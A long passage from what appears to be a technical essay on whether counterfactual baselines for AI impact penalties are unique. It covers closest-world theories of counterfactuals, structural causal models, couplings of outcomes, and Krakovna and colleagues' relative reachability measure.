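2. He passes "the quarter-mile mark or the half-mile mark" exactly when he passes the quarter-mile mark. So if he had passed either of them, he would not have passed the half-mile mark.
3. If he had passed some nearer mark but not the half-mile mark, then of course he would not have passed the half-mile mark.
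4. Steps 2 and 3 reach the same result from two suppositions, which together cover every way of making progress. So if he had got any distance at all, he would not have passed the half-mile mark.
5. The same reasoning applies to every other mark. By infinite agglomeration, if he had got any distance at all, he would have passed no marks, which means he would have got nowhere.

The conclusion is absurd, since people can walk. Lewis's theory blocks step 5. On that theory, the man would have got some distance, but for each mark, he would not have passed it. Bacon thinks the argument goes wrong before step 5 and supports this with a parallel puzzle. A button dispenses a chocolate the first time someone presses it and a painful shock every time after that, and a man has faced it every day for an infinite past. The same steps lead to the claim that if he had left the button alone up to some day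 or other, he would have pressed it today. That claim is implausible even before it is combined with infinitely many others.

Fine rejects step 2 because on his theory logically equivalent antecedents can have different consequences. Bacon gives an example of two sentences whose antecedents are logically equivalent. "If I went to the beach, I would enjoy myself" sounds true, but "If I went to the beach or went there and was bitten by a shark, I would enjoy myself" sounds false.

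Bacon replies that such judgments would also support false conclusions. Suppose that "if A or B, then C" means "if A, then C, and if B, then C", and that we may reorder, regroup and repeat the parts of an antecedent. Then if I would enjoy a hot drink and I would enjoy a roller coaster, I would enjoy a hot drink on a roller coaster. Fine's 2012 theory avoids this conclusion by letting us join two antecedents with "or" only when they exclude each other, a restriction that Bacon finds unprincipled.

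If Fine is right, an action understood as a set of worlds might not have a single most specific outcome, even though infinite agglomeration holds. Two logically equivalent descriptions of the no-op could have different outcomes, and the designer would have to specify which description the penalty uses.

Bacon rejects the rule behind step 4, which lets us combine two suppositions that lead to the same result. Caie, in *Benardete's Paradox and the Logic of Counterfactuals*, instead holds that the gods' intentions could not all be effective together, so step 1 and its counterparts cannot all be true. He compares them with three claims about a quiz: if Joshua answered, he would be right; if Aparna answered, she would be right; but if either of them answered, at least one of them would be wrong. These claims are plainly inconsistent, and they are inconsistent on both Stalnaker's and Lewis's theories.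 With infinitely many people, the corresponding claims are still inconsistent on Stalnaker's theory, but they are consistent on Lewis's unless we add the limit assumption. Caie counts this in favor of the limit assumption.

Caie's solution also has a drawback, because it is hard to see why the gods could not all be ready to stop the man at once. Any one of them could surely be ready, and their intentions seem independent of one another. Still, the puzzle gives little reason to reject infinite agglomeration, since only Lewis's solution rejects it, while those of Bacon, Caie and Fine all keep it.

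### What selection functions rule out

Stalnaker's selection functions do not allow for an agent that runs forever and for which worlds with a later shutdown are always closer to the actual world. Suppose a function selects a single world for "the agent shuts down at some step", and the agent shuts down at step n in that world. The function should then select the same world for the narrower supposition that the agent shuts down at step n or step n + 1. But if later shutdowns are closer, it has to select a world in which the agent shuts down at step n + 1, which is a contradiction.

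*Incompleteness in Quantified Conditional Logic* (Kocurek, Walsh and Weiss, 2026) uses a general version of this argument. Its formula combines three claims: there is at least one thing; F could be true of each thing; and for each x there is some y such that, if F were true of x or y, it would not be true of x. If the things are steps and F means "the agent shuts down at this step", the formula describes the agent that runs forever. The formula is false in every model in which selection functions take propositions and meet Stalnaker's conditions.

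However, the axioms that Stalnaker and Richmond Thomason published in 1970 do not rule out an endless series of closer worlds. Kocurek and colleagues construct a model that contains such a series and still satisfies all the axioms, because the sentences of the language can pick out only very simple sets of those worlds. Stalnaker and Thomason's proof that the axioms are complete used selection functions that take sentences as input. Kocurek and colleagues conclude that the axioms do not describe any class of selection functions that take propositions.

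In a follow-up, Kocurek and colleagues show that adding more axioms can't solve the problem. In a language with "all" and "some", we can use closeness to arrange things in a sequence that behaves like the natural numbers, then define addition and multiplication on it. Each sentence of arithmetic is true exactly when a corresponding sentence about conditionals is valid. No mechanical procedure lists all the truths of arithmetic, so none lists all the valid sentences of Stalnaker's logic.

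The limit assumption does not cause this, because dropping it leaves the logic unchanged. Two other conditions together have the same effect as the assumption. Under uniqueness, the function selects at most one world for each proposition. Under uniformity, it selects the same world for P and Q if the world selected for P is in Q and the world selected for Q is in P. We can then call a world v closer than u if the function selects v from the pair {v, u}. This ranks all the worlds that the function ever selects, and every nonempty set of them has a closest member. A designer who wants a function from propositions to single worlds therefore cannot accept both conditions and also allow an endless series of closer worlds.

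These results limit what anyone can prove about all such functions, but they do not prevent a particular function from returning a definite baseline.

### Ties between closest worlds

Suppose nobody flipped a certain fair coin. For Lewis, worlds where it was flipped and landed heads and worlds where it was flipped and landed tails can be equally close to the actual world, as with the lamp, so "if flipped, it would have landed heads" and "if flipped, it would have landed tails" are both false. For Stalnaker, "if flipped, it would have landed heads, or if flipped, it would have landed tails" is true, because the selection function returns only one world.

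The natural objection to Stalnaker is that nothing about the coin could determine which world that is. He answered it with supervaluation, a method for handling vague language. A vague sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making it precise, false if false on every one, and otherwise neither. Each acceptable way of making closeness precise gives a different selection function. Some functions select a world with heads and others a world with tails, so it is indeterminate whether the coin would have landed heads. But every function selects one or the other, so it is true that the coin would have landed heads or would have landed tails.

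The two views agree on which counterfactuals about the no-op we can truly assert. In the room with the vase and the lamp, Lewis treats v1 and v2 as tied, while Stalnaker allows one selection function that returns v1 and another that returns v2. A counterfactual about the no-op is therefore true for Lewis, and determinately true for Stalnaker, if its consequent holds at both v1 and v2. On both views, the strongest thing we can truly assert about the outcome is that the vase would have been intact. They disagree about "the lamp would have been on", which is false for Lewis and indeterminate for Stalnaker.

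The disagreement does affect how we describe the penalty. In that room, the penalty could be β or 2β when d counted every feature. On Stalnaker's view, there is a single baseline world, but it is indeterminate which world that is, and therefore which penalty applies. Lewis's view is that there is no single baseline world. The designer can't get a specific value for the penalty from either view.

One argument for Stalnaker's side comes from chance. It seems right that an unflipped fair coin had a 50% chance that it would have landed heads if flipped. If "it would have landed heads" were false, as Lewis says, its chance should be 0. Bacon generalizes this argument. If the chance of A □→ B equals the chance of B given A, call it x, then the chance of A □→ not-B is 1 − x. The two conditionals cannot both be true when A has a nonzero chance, so the chance that one of them is true is x + (1 − x)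 = 1. Well-known results show that the chance of a conditional cannot equal the conditional chance in every case, but Bacon argues that restricted versions of the principle are consistent.

In Leitgeb's chance-based theory, conditional excluded middle holds if every conditional chance is either 0 or 1, a condition he calls counterfactual determinism. Stalnaker's theory is then a special case of Leitgeb's. A deterministic environment meets this condition for the result of a no-op, but the room with the random lamp does not.

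### Conditional excluded middle without a closest world

Stalnaker's theory combines conditional excluded middle with the limit assumption, but Eric Swanson proposed in 2012 to keep the first without the second. He ranks the ways of making a sentence precise from worse to better, without requiring a best one. As Bacon explains it, a sentence counts as true if it is true on some way of making it precise and on every other way that is at least as good.

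Suppose again that the agent runs forever, that the nth way of making closeness precise selects the history in which it shuts down at step n, and that later ways are better. Each way selects a single history, so conditional excluded middle holds under all of them. "It would have shut down at step 7" is false under the eighth way and every later one, so it counts as false. "It would have shut down at an even-numbered step" alternates between true and false forever as n increases, so it counts as neither.

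Bacon objects that on Swanson's theory, an infinite conjunction of true sentences may not be true. For each n, it counts as true that the agent would still have been running at step n. But on every way of making closeness precise, at least one of these infinitely many counterfactuals is false, so their conjunction counts as false. On Lewis's theory, truths about what would have happened can be jointly impossible, but an infinite conjunction of true sentences is still true.

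Bacon points out that a non-principal ultrafilter avoids this problem, although he doesn't recommend it. Conditional excluded middle holds, infinite agglomeration fails, and finite conjunctions behave normally. But then every failure of infinite agglomeration produces consequences that can't all be true together. If each of B₁, B₂, B₃, … would have been true but their conjunction would not, conditional excluded middle implies that at least one of them would have been false.

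When agglomeration holds for numbered lists, conditional excluded middle can also imply a single exact outcome. Take the marble on the one-meter track. By conditional excluded middle, either it would have stopped in the left half or it would have stopped in the right half. Whichever half it is, we can divide it in two and ask again, without end. The answers form a numbered list, so agglomeration lets us combine them. No two points fit all the answers, because the intervals shrink toward zero length. If the combined answers are consistent, exactly one point fits them all, and the marble would have stopped there.

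The same argument works for any environment whose histories can be written as infinite strings of zeros and ones, because it can be applied to one digit at a time. There could be exceptions for much larger collections of worlds, but Bacon notes that the standard axioms of set theory are not enough to prove that one exists. For practical purposes, then, conditional excluded middle and agglomeration for numbered lists together imply that each possible action has a single world as its outcome.

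### Similarity and chance

The philosopher Alan Hájek objects to the use of similarity itself. According to quantum mechanics, a dropped plate has a tiny chance of flying off sideways. So if I had dropped a plate, it might have flown off sideways, which seems to imply that it is not true that it would have fallen to the floor. Leitgeb attributes this version of the argument to John Hawthorne and notes that Hájek gives similar ones. If these arguments are sound, most ordinary counterfactuals are false.

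A defender of similarity can reply that worlds in which plates fly sideways are too unlike ours to be among the closest. Hájek argues that this is irrelevant because, if I had dropped the plate, its path would have been a matter of chance, and the chances don't depend on which result is more like actual history.

This worry applies to impact penalties because a penalty measures how far the actual state is from the baseline. Suppose again that the vase is broken and the lamp is on. If closeness counts every resemblance to the actual world, the tie between v1 and v2 is broken in favor of v1, but only because the lamp happens to be on in both v1 and the actual world. v3, in which the vase breaks even though the robot stands still, is closer than either, and with v3 as the baseline, the penalty is 0. In general, if closeness and deviation count the same features, the closest no-op world is the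 one with the smallest penalty.

Lewis used a different standard of similarity. In his later work, he gave most weight to avoiding large violations of the laws of nature and to matching history before the supposed event, and little or no weight to resemblances afterward. That standard excludes v3 if a vase breaking by itself would violate the laws, and v1 and v2 tie again. A designer who relies on closeness therefore has to specify which resemblances count, and if later ones don't, closeness doesn't determine how chance events turn out.

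Leitgeb tries to defend ordinary counterfactuals without relying on similarity. He denies that most of them are false, at least if approximate truth is enough. "If I had dropped the plate, it would have fallen" is approximately true because the chance of an exception is so small. Hájek (2014), in *Probabilities of counterfactuals and counterfactual probabilities*, criticizes this theory and a related one by Dorothy Edgington, and finds it surprising that conditionals need probabilities when other parts of language apparently do not.

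Approximate truth has a more specific drawback for impact penalties, because agglomeration fails on this reading. Suppose a robot works in a warehouse with 1,000 vases, and each vase has an independent chance of 0.001 of breaking while the robot stands still. With a threshold of 0.99, it is approximately true of each vase that it would have survived, but the chance that all would have survived is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. A baseline that includes every approximately true claim about single vases therefore contains 1,000 whole vases, although at least one would probably have broken. Raising the threshold to 1 restores agglomeration, but then it is no longer true of any vase that it would have survived.

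## Does a causal model fix a unique outcome?

Researchers in AI and statistics often answer counterfactual questions with structural causal models, which don't require ranking worlds by similarity or setting a threshold for chance. In a model without feedback, the equations and the background noise determine exactly one answer to "what would have happened if the robot had stood still?" But most impact penalties rely on Markov decision processes, which don't include these equations or the noise.

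### Equations, noise and interventions

Take the room with the vase again, and a visitor who sometimes knocks the vase over. Three variables describe the room, each equal to 0 or 1. A is 1 if the robot walks straight through the vase and 0 if it performs the no-op. D is 1 if a visitor comes in. B is 1 if the vase breaks. The background noise U stands for whatever brings visitors to the door, and it equals 1 with probability 0.1. The equations are

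A = 1

D = U

B = max(A, D)

The first equation is the robot's policy, and the last one means that the vase breaks if the robot walks through it, a visitor comes in, or both. Each equation runs from causes on the right to an effect on the left, so smashing the vase by hand would set B to 1 but would not bring a visitor to the door.

An intervention replaces the equation for one variable with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged. To suppose that the robot performed the no-op, we replace A = 1 with A = 0.

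Computing a counterfactual takes three steps: abduction, intervention and prediction (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026, *WhatIf*). Suppose the robot walked through the vase and a camera in the hallway recorded no visitor.

1. Infer the noise from what happened. No visitor came, so U = 0.
2. Change the action by setting A = 0.
3. Recompute everything else with the same noise. D = 0 and B = max(0, 0) = 0, so the vase would have been whole.

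Without the camera, the broken vase gives no evidence about visitors, because the robot would have broken it anyway. U still equals 1 with probability 0.1, so there is a 10% chance that the vase would have broken without the robot. Each value of the noise U fixes what would have happened, but the designer does not know which value is actual. *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemi, Lally and colleagues, 2024) likewise notes that the counterfactual outcome is deterministic in theory, but that observations often fit several settings of the noise.

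The inference step is easy to leave out when the model is a learned simulator, or "world model", that generates a possible future for each action. A simulator could generate two plausible futures, one in which the robot moves and one in which it waits. If a visitor comes in only in the second, the difference between the futures is not the effect of moving. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) warns that a supposed counterfactual is only "conditional generation with causal language attached" if there is no calibrated estimate of the background factors.

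### One outcome for each setting of the noise

A causal model is acyclic if we can order its variables so that each equation uses only the noise and earlier variables. In the room with the visitor, the order A, D, B works. Given the noise, we can compute the variables in order, and each equation gives exactly one value. An intervention only replaces an equation with a constant, so the same order still works. An acyclic model therefore has exactly one solution for every combination of noise and intervention.

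Let w* be the solution when A = 0. Then A = 0 □→ C is true exactly when C contains w*. The most specific outcome is therefore the single world w*, and right weakening, infinite agglomeration, consistency and conditional excluded middle all hold. Halpern works with finitely many variables, but the argument also covers an inaction rollout with no last step, as long as each variable depends only on finitely many earlier ones. For the wobbling vase, the noise at each step determines whether the vase would have fallen then. The solution is found without comparing candidates, so there is no endless series of better ones.

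This uniqueness depends on an assumption, which is clearest in the room with the random lamp. A standard causal model includes a noise variable for the lamp's sensor, and that variable has a value even though the sensor never ran. Using the model therefore means assuming that there is a fact about how the lamp would have been set.

In *Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2024) calls this assumption unrealistic, along with the assumption that an effect has only one possible value once its causes are fixed. He replaces the equations with multi-valued ones, so that the same inputs can allow several outputs. Standing still can then allow both settings of the lamp, and the tie between v1 and v2 returns. Beckers limits ties by preserving the solutions that the equations actually had. If the robot stood still and the sensor turned the lamp on, the lamp would also be on in a counterfactual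 world where only something unrelated changed, such as the position of the box.

The language of causal models is narrower than that of closest-world theories. In Halpern's version, a supposition sets one or more variables to particular values, such as "the robot performs the no-op and the visitor stays away". The consequent can be any combination of claims about the variables, built with "and", "or" and "not". But a supposition can't contain "or", because an intervention replaces specific equations in a specific way. "If the robot had stood still or turned left" therefore has no obvious meaning in such a model. Nor does "if the agent had shut down at some step", which is a long "or" over steps. The language also excludes suppositions about the noise and counterfactuals inside other counterfactuals. It can express the stepwise baseline, through suppositions such as "if the robot had performed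 the no-op at step 5", and the inaction baseline over any finite number of steps.

### Causal models and closest worlds

David Galles and Judea Pearl claimed in 1998 that acyclic causal models add no restrictions on counterfactuals beyond those in Lewis's theory. Halpern shows that they do add some. Take three switches, all off, and suppose that the closest world with switch 1 on is the one where only switch 1 is on. The next closest is the one where all three are on, and every other world is further away. Three counterfactuals are then true:

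- If switches 1 and 2 were on, switch 3 would be on.
- If switches 1 and 3 were on, switch 2 would be on.
- If switch 1 were on, switches 2 and 3 would be off.

Lewis's theory allows a case in which, given that switch 1 is on, turning on switch 2 affects switch 3 and turning on switch 3 affects switch 2. No acyclic causal model allows this, because it lists its variables in an order where an earlier variable cannot depend on a later one.

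Halpern then proves that the same formulas are valid in acyclic causal models and in a narrower class of closest-world structures, which he calls recursive. A structure is recursive if its variables can be listed so that setting a later one never changes an earlier one. To turn a causal model into such a structure, he treats each assignment of values to all the variables, including the noise, as a world. The closest world in which the robot stands still is then the solution of the equations with A = 0 and the noise unchanged from the actual world.

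In Halpern's construction, a closest world must share the actual noise and obey the equations that remain after the intervention. This suggests a reply to the worry that closeness could favor baselines that happen to resemble the actual result. A world where the vase breaks by itself, making the penalty 0, qualifies only if the equations and the noise produce it.

### Feedback

Solving the equations one at a time is impossible if two variables depend on each other. Suppose a robot hurried through a corridor before a person arrived. If it had performed the no-op for one step, the two would have met halfway. Let H be 1 if the person would have passed on the north side, where a vase stands on a table, and let R be 1 if the robot would have. Each adapts to the other by taking the side that the other leaves free:

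H = 1 − R

R = 1 − H

These equations have two solutions, one with the person on the north side and one with the robot there. Now suppose instead that the robot carries the person's bag and always walks on the same side as the person, while the person prefers to keep away from it:

H = 1 − R

R = H

Substituting the second equation into the first gives H = 1 − H, which has no solution.

In Halpern's semantics, a counterfactual is true if its consequent holds in all the solutions, and trivially true if there are none. The most specific outcome is therefore the set of solutions. In the case with two solutions, it is true that either the person or the robot, but not both, would have passed the vase, yet neither "the person would have" nor "the robot would have" is true. Conditional excluded middle therefore fails, as it did for the lamp. In the case with no solutions, the most specific outcome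 is the impossible proposition, so "the vase would have broken" and "the vase would have stayed whole" are both true. Right weakening and agglomeration hold in both cases, but a model with feedback is not guaranteed to determine a single world.

Whether a causal model fixes a unique outcome depends on which variables the supposition sets. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2016) calls a model uniquely solvable for a group of variables if, for almost every setting of the noise and every setting of the other variables, the group's equations have exactly one solution. Neither corridor model is uniquely solvable for H and R together, but both are for H alone. If the supposition also fixes what the robot does in the corridor, as an inaction rollout does, then R is a constant and H = 1 − R has one solution. The cycle remains if the robot resumes its normal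 policy after one no-op, and fixing the robot's actions does not remove a cycle between two people.

Adding time usually removes the cycle, for example by having each party respond to where the other was one step earlier. If the person and the ordinary robot start on opposite sides, they stay there. If they start on the same side, they both switch at every step and keep blocking each other. The person and the bag-carrying robot repeatedly go through all four combinations of sides. Each step now has exactly one outcome, though it depends on where the two started and on when we make the comparison. A Markov decision process computes each state from the previous one, so it has no cycles of this kind. The graph in *WhatIf* has none either, because its arrows run only from one time step to the next. Feedback becomes a problem when a single step is long enough for people and agents to respond to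 each other within it.

Some models with feedback still have a unique solution for every intervention, but Halpern shows that closeness can't always explain those solutions. His example amounts to three alarms in a ring, where each alarm sounds exactly when the one before it sounds and the one after it is silent. With no intervention, all three are silent. If we set off any one alarm, the next one in the ring sounds and the third stays silent.

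Suppose we could rank worlds by closeness, and take the closest world where at least one alarm sounds. If alarm 1 sounds in it, it is also one of the closest worlds where alarm 1 sounds, so alarm 2 sounds and alarm 3 is silent. But then it is also one of the closest worlds where alarm 2 sounds, so alarm 3 must sound, which is a contradiction. The same argument works starting from alarm 2 or alarm 3. No ranking therefore produces the outcomes of all three interventions, even though each intervention has one most specific outcome. Galles and Pearl missed this because they set aside a principle of Lewis's logic about suppositions with "or", which their language can't express. The proof uses such a supposition, "at least one alarm sounds", as a necessary intermediate step, although the result doesn't contain one.

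Halpern doubts that models like the ring matter much in practice and knows of no interesting real situation that such a model captures. The ring is still useful for the question of baselines because it shows that a unique outcome doesn't require a closest world.

### What a Markov decision process leaves out

A causal model of an environment has an equation s' = f(s, a, u) and a probability distribution for the noise u. From these we can calculate the transition probabilities p(s' | s, a) of a Markov decision process. We cannot recover the equation from p, because many different equations produce the same p. The transition probabilities are enough for prediction and planning but, as Kazemi and colleagues point out, not for counterfactuals.

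Suppose the wind rolls a ball into one of four bins. The robot's action changes the probabilities as follows:

| | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bin 3 | Bin 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot moves | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Robot waits | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The robot moved, and the ball landed in bin 2. Where would it have landed if the robot had waited?

One way to build a causal model is to let u be a random number between 0 and 1 and divide that range into four intervals, each as long as the probability of its bin. If the intervals are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, bin 2 covers 0.4 to 0.6 when the robot moves, and bin 3 covers the same range when it waits. A ball that landed in bin 2 when the robot moved would therefore certainly have landed in bin 3 if the robot had waited. The order 2, 1, 3, 4 also matches every number in the table, but bin 2 then covers 0 to 0.2 for both actions, so the ball would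 certainly have landed in bin 2 again.

Michael Oberst and David Sontag use a similar construction in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019). They object to answers like "bin 3" because waiting makes bin 3 less likely and doesn't change the probability of bin 2. They rule out such answers with a condition called counterfactual stability, under which the outcome stays the same unless changing the action raises the probability of some alternative relative to that of the actual outcome.

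Their Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition. It adds an independent draw from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each state's probability, and the state with the highest total comes next. This is equivalent to a race in which each bin has a random finishing time, exponentially distributed with a rate equal to the bin's probability, and the ball lands in the bin that finishes first. Suppose bin 2 wins at time T when the robot moves. If the robot waits instead, bin 2's time stays the same, bins 1 and 3 finish later, and bin 4's time is divided by four. If bin 4 was X behind, it now wins when (T + X)/4 < T, that is, when X < 3T. X and T are exponentially distributed with rates 0.1 and 1, so the ball still lands in bin 2 with probability 1/(1 + 0.3), or about 0.77, and lands in bin 4 with probability of about 0.23.

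The same table has now led to three different answers. Several noise models fit the same transition probabilities, so *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) adopts the Gumbel-max model to get a single answer. That choice is based on an intuition about stability, not on evidence about the wind.

Even with this choice, the observed history can stop influencing the counterfactual over a long comparison. Kazemi and colleagues prove that if no next state is possible in both the counterfactual and actual histories, a Gumbel-max counterfactual is just the ordinary transition probability, so the observation has no influence at that step. They remove actions that lead away from the observed path, and in tests on a grid world and on models of an epidemic and of sepsis, they still found optimal or nearly optimal policies. This remedy isn't available for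 an inaction baseline, where the action at every step must be the no-op. The longer the agent has acted, the more likely it is that the two histories no longer overlap.

### The gust and the vase

The smallest example of the problem needs only two outcomes. A gust of wind may break a vase, and the vase breaks with probability 1/2 whether the agent acts or waits. The Markov decision process contains nothing else about the matter. A coupling assigns probabilities to pairs of outcomes, one for acting and one for waiting, on the same occasion. Three causal models give three different couplings:

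- **Shared:** one gust decides the vase's fate, and the agent's action makes no difference.
- **Independent:** the action changes the air currents so thoroughly that what would happen after acting gives no information about what would happen after waiting.
- **Opposed:** acting turns the vase around. A gust from the east topples it in its new position, a gust from the west topples it in its old one, and the two directions are equally likely.

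| | Shared | Independent | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks either way | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Breaks only if the agent acts | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Breaks only if the agent waits | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Survives either way | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Total chance of breaking if the agent acts | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Total chance of breaking if the agent waits | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Chance that waiting would have saved a vase that broke after the agent acted | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

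These are three points on a continuous scale. The probability q that the vase breaks either way can be anything from 0 to 1/2. The vase also survives either way with probability q, and each of the two mixed cases has probability 1/2 − q. A penalty for the broken vase depends on q.

No experiment that tries one action at a time can reveal q. In each trial the agent either acts or waits before the gust arrives, and we see only the result of that choice. The vase breaks with probability 1/2 whatever q is. If each trial has a fresh gust, any particular record of n trials has probability (1/2)ⁿ under every coupling, even if the agent chooses each action based on earlier results, so running more trials doesn't help. An experimenter who measured the wind's direction could tell the shared gust from the opposed one, but that would add a variable to the model, and the same question would arise for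 any noise left unmeasured.

The coupling is unique exactly when at least one of the two actions has a certain outcome. If the no-op always leads to the same state, that state can be paired with the results of the agent's action in only one way, so a one-step baseline has no coupling problem even when the agent's action involves chance. If both outcomes are uncertain, some result of the action has probability x and some result of the no-op has probability y, both strictly between 0 and 1. If the results are independent, they occur together with probability xy. Under another coupling, they occur together with probability equal to the smaller of x and y, which is larger than xy.

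Yang and colleagues prove the general point for world models with noise U drawn from a normal distribution. In the first model, both actions lead to U. In the second, one action leads to U and the other to −U. Each action's outcomes have the same distribution in both models, so training data can't distinguish the models. The data do determine the average effect of switching actions, which is zero in both. If we predict a counterfactual by adding this average effect to the actual outcome, the mean squared error equals the variance of the individual effect. For the vase, with 1 for broken and 0 for whole, this error is 0 for the shared gust, 1/2 for independent outcomes and 1 for the opposed gust.

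A model that predicts the average outcome cannot recover the individual one by becoming more accurate, as *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) concludes from a similar example in which an outcome of u under one action can go with either u or 1 − u under the other. *WorldKernel* (2026) tested Claude, a language model, on a related question. Given a treatment that raises the chance of an outcome from 0.5 to 0.7, Claude had to estimate the probability that a treated person who had the outcome would not have had it without treatment. This probability is 0.286 if the treatment never prevents the outcome, 0.5 if the results with and without treatment are independent, and as high as 0.714 if they are related in other ways. Claude answered 0.40 all five times. The paper describes this as the estimate for independence, although its own figure for independence is 0.5. The data Claude received were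 compatible with every value from 0.286 to 0.714, so they did not determine a single correct answer.

### Where the joint distribution comes from

If experiments can't determine the coupling, a modeler has to specify it. *Counterfactual spaces* (Park, Yang and Icard, 2026) makes it an explicit part of the model by assigning probabilities directly to pairs of worlds, one factual and one counterfactual. For example, two flips of a fair coin, one in each world, can be independent or can always match. An intermediate example involves patients with a 90% chance of surviving a disease. A patient survives in both worlds with probability 0.89 and dies in both with probability 0.09, so someone who survived in the factual world has about a 99% chance of surviving in the other.

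Park and colleagues object that structural causal models always use the same noise in both worlds. The three models of the gust all do this, and differ only in how their equations use the noise. Counterfactual spaces also allow the noise to change, so the worlds can differ even when the action is the same. Suppose the robot waited and the vase broke, but a fresh gust blows in the counterfactual world. Then the vase has a one-half chance of surviving there even if the robot still waits. An impact penalty built on such a space could penalize the robot for doing nothing, which structural causal models rule out by holding the noise fixed.

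*WhatIf* instead builds the coupling into a simulator for robots that handle objects. The model uses what happened to infer a single physical situation, including masses, friction and random disturbances. It passes that situation through a graph of contacts for each possible action, so all the predicted futures share it. Yang and colleagues add a "round-trip" test to the training to keep the inferred situation from depending on the action. The model predicts the result of another action, infers the situation from that prediction, and must then recover what really happened.

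However, the round-trip test doesn't settle the coupling. With the opposed gust, a vase that broke after the agent acted would have survived if the agent had waited. That survival implies an east wind, which in turn implies that the vase breaks when the agent acts, so the opposed gust passes the test. The shared gust also passes, as do both of Yang and colleagues' models, with U and with −U. Independent outcomes fail, but only because the result of waiting contains no information about the result of acting, which may be how the world is. The paper describes experiments to evaluate the system but reports no results.

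In *Twin Rollouts* (2026), a video world model generates the factual sequence, so the random numbers behind it are known exactly and don't have to be inferred. The model then changes an action partway through and generates a second sequence with the same random numbers. In a small deterministic test environment, parts of the scene that the change could not affect were nearly identical in the two sequences, and the remaining differences were model errors. The comparison is precise, but it holds fixed the random numbers used by the video model, not physical sources of randomness such as the wind.

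Hand-written simulators have the same limitation. Yang and colleagues plan to copy a simulated state and run a different action with the same random seed, which gives both outcomes for one occasion. But the seed fixes only a list of random numbers. In the example of the ball and four bins, the same number puts the ball in bin 2 or bin 3 depending on how the programmer ordered the intervals.

The statistician Philip Dawid concludes from this lack of evidence that a theory of counterfactuals isn't worth developing. He separates the effects of causes, such as how often vases break when a robot waits, from the causes of effects, such as whether this robot's move broke this vase. Experiments can answer only the first kind of question. Park and colleagues agree that nobody can validate counterfactuals without assumptions, but they think a formal theory is still worth having because counterfactual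 reasoning is basic to human thought. The disagreement matters for an impact penalty only if the penalty depends on what would have happened on the same occasion. A penalty that compares only the probabilities for each action needs no coupling.

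## Does relative reachability have a unique baseline?

Relative reachability compares the state the agent reached with the state that would have resulted if it had done nothing. Suppose for now that the designer has defined "nothing" as one fixed action, the no-op. In a deterministic environment, the no-op leads to exactly one state, so the baseline is unique. When chance affects the outcome, the formula still requires a single baseline state, but the transition probabilities give only a distribution over states. The average penalty then depends on the coupling, which is the joint distribution of the actual and baseline states.

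### Reachability

Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max_π E[γ_r^{N_π(x; y)}]

Here N_π(x; y) is the number of steps policy π takes to get from x to y, E is the average over random outcomes, and γ_r is a discount factor greater than 0 and at most 1. Because of the maximum, R describes the agent's best route. If that route takes exactly ten steps and γ_r = 0.99, R is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. If y is unreachable, R is 0, and R(y; y) is always 1. Without discounting (γ_r = 1), R is the agent's highest achievable probability of ever reaching y.

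Discounting matters for damage that the agent can repair. On AXRP, host Daniel Filan asked Krakovna about an agent that breaks a vase and then mends it. She explained that the states with a whole vase remain fully reachable without discounting. Discounting makes them less reachable than if the agent had walked around the vase, because mending takes time.

The deviation measure averages the losses of reachability over all states s in the environment:

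d_RR(s_t; s'_t) = (1/|S|) Σ_s max(R(s'_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0)

where |S| is the number of states. The maximum with 0 discards every gain, so making one state easier to reach never compensates for making another harder to reach.

Krakovna and colleagues consider two vases that an agent can break but not mend. There are four states: both whole, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. Suppose the agent broke the first vase and the baseline has both whole. All four states are reachable from the baseline but only two from the current state, so undiscounted RR is 2/4 = 1/2. With discounting it is (1 + γ_r)/4. If the baseline instead has only the second vase broken, RR is 1/4 because the agent can no longer reach that state, even though the baseline and current states each have one broken vase.

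Only the baseline state s'_t can fail to be unique. R is unique even in a stochastic environment, because its definition averages over chance and takes the maximum over policies, which is a single number even when several policies achieve it.

Some ties between baseline states don't affect RR either. In the room with the random lamp, the vase was intact in all the closest no-op worlds, but the lamp was on in some and off in others. Suppose the agent can flip the lamp and break the vase at any time. All four states are then reachable from either candidate baseline. If the vase is now broken, only two are reachable from the current state, so undiscounted RR is 1/2 for both candidates. But if the vase is broken, the lamp is on, and nobody can change the lamp after this step, RR is 1/4 if the baseline lamp is on and 1/2 if it is off.

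### Comparing futures

Reachability accounts for what the agent could do in the future, but not for what will happen if it does nothing more. Inaction rollouts account for that. Suppose a vase is on a table next to a conveyor belt, and a vase on the belt falls off and breaks after two steps. There are four states: on the table, on the belt with two steps to go, on the belt with one step to go, and broken. Until the vase breaks, the agent can put it on the belt, take it off again, or let it fall.

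The agent now puts the vase on the belt. In the stepwise baseline, the vase is still on the table. All four states are reachable from both positions, so d_RR is 0, and it stays 0 when the vase later falls in both branches.

Krakovna and colleagues therefore replace the reachability of each state x with its average along an inaction rollout:

RV_x(s) = (1 − γ) Σ_k γ^k R(s_k; x)

where s_k is the state after k no-ops starting from s, and k runs from 0 upward without end. The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1. The stepwise penalty is then the same average of losses as before, with RV_x(s'_t) − RV_x(s_t) in place of the difference in R.

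On the baseline branch, the vase stays on the table, so RV is 1 for every x. On the actual branch, the vase is whole for the first two states of the rollout and broken from then on, so RV is (1 − γ)(1 + γ) = 1 − γ² for each of the three whole-vase states. The penalty is (3/4)γ², or about 0.61 if γ = 0.9. The agent receives this penalty when it puts the vase on the belt, and no further penalty while it stands still.

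Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single later step, step 9 in their experiments. This takes less computation but misses any damage that happens afterward.

The sum has no last term, so a program needs a shortcut. Let I(s) be the state that follows one no-op from s. The rollout from s is s itself followed by the rollout from I(s), which gives

RV_x(s) = (1 − γ)R(s; x) + γRV_x(I(s))

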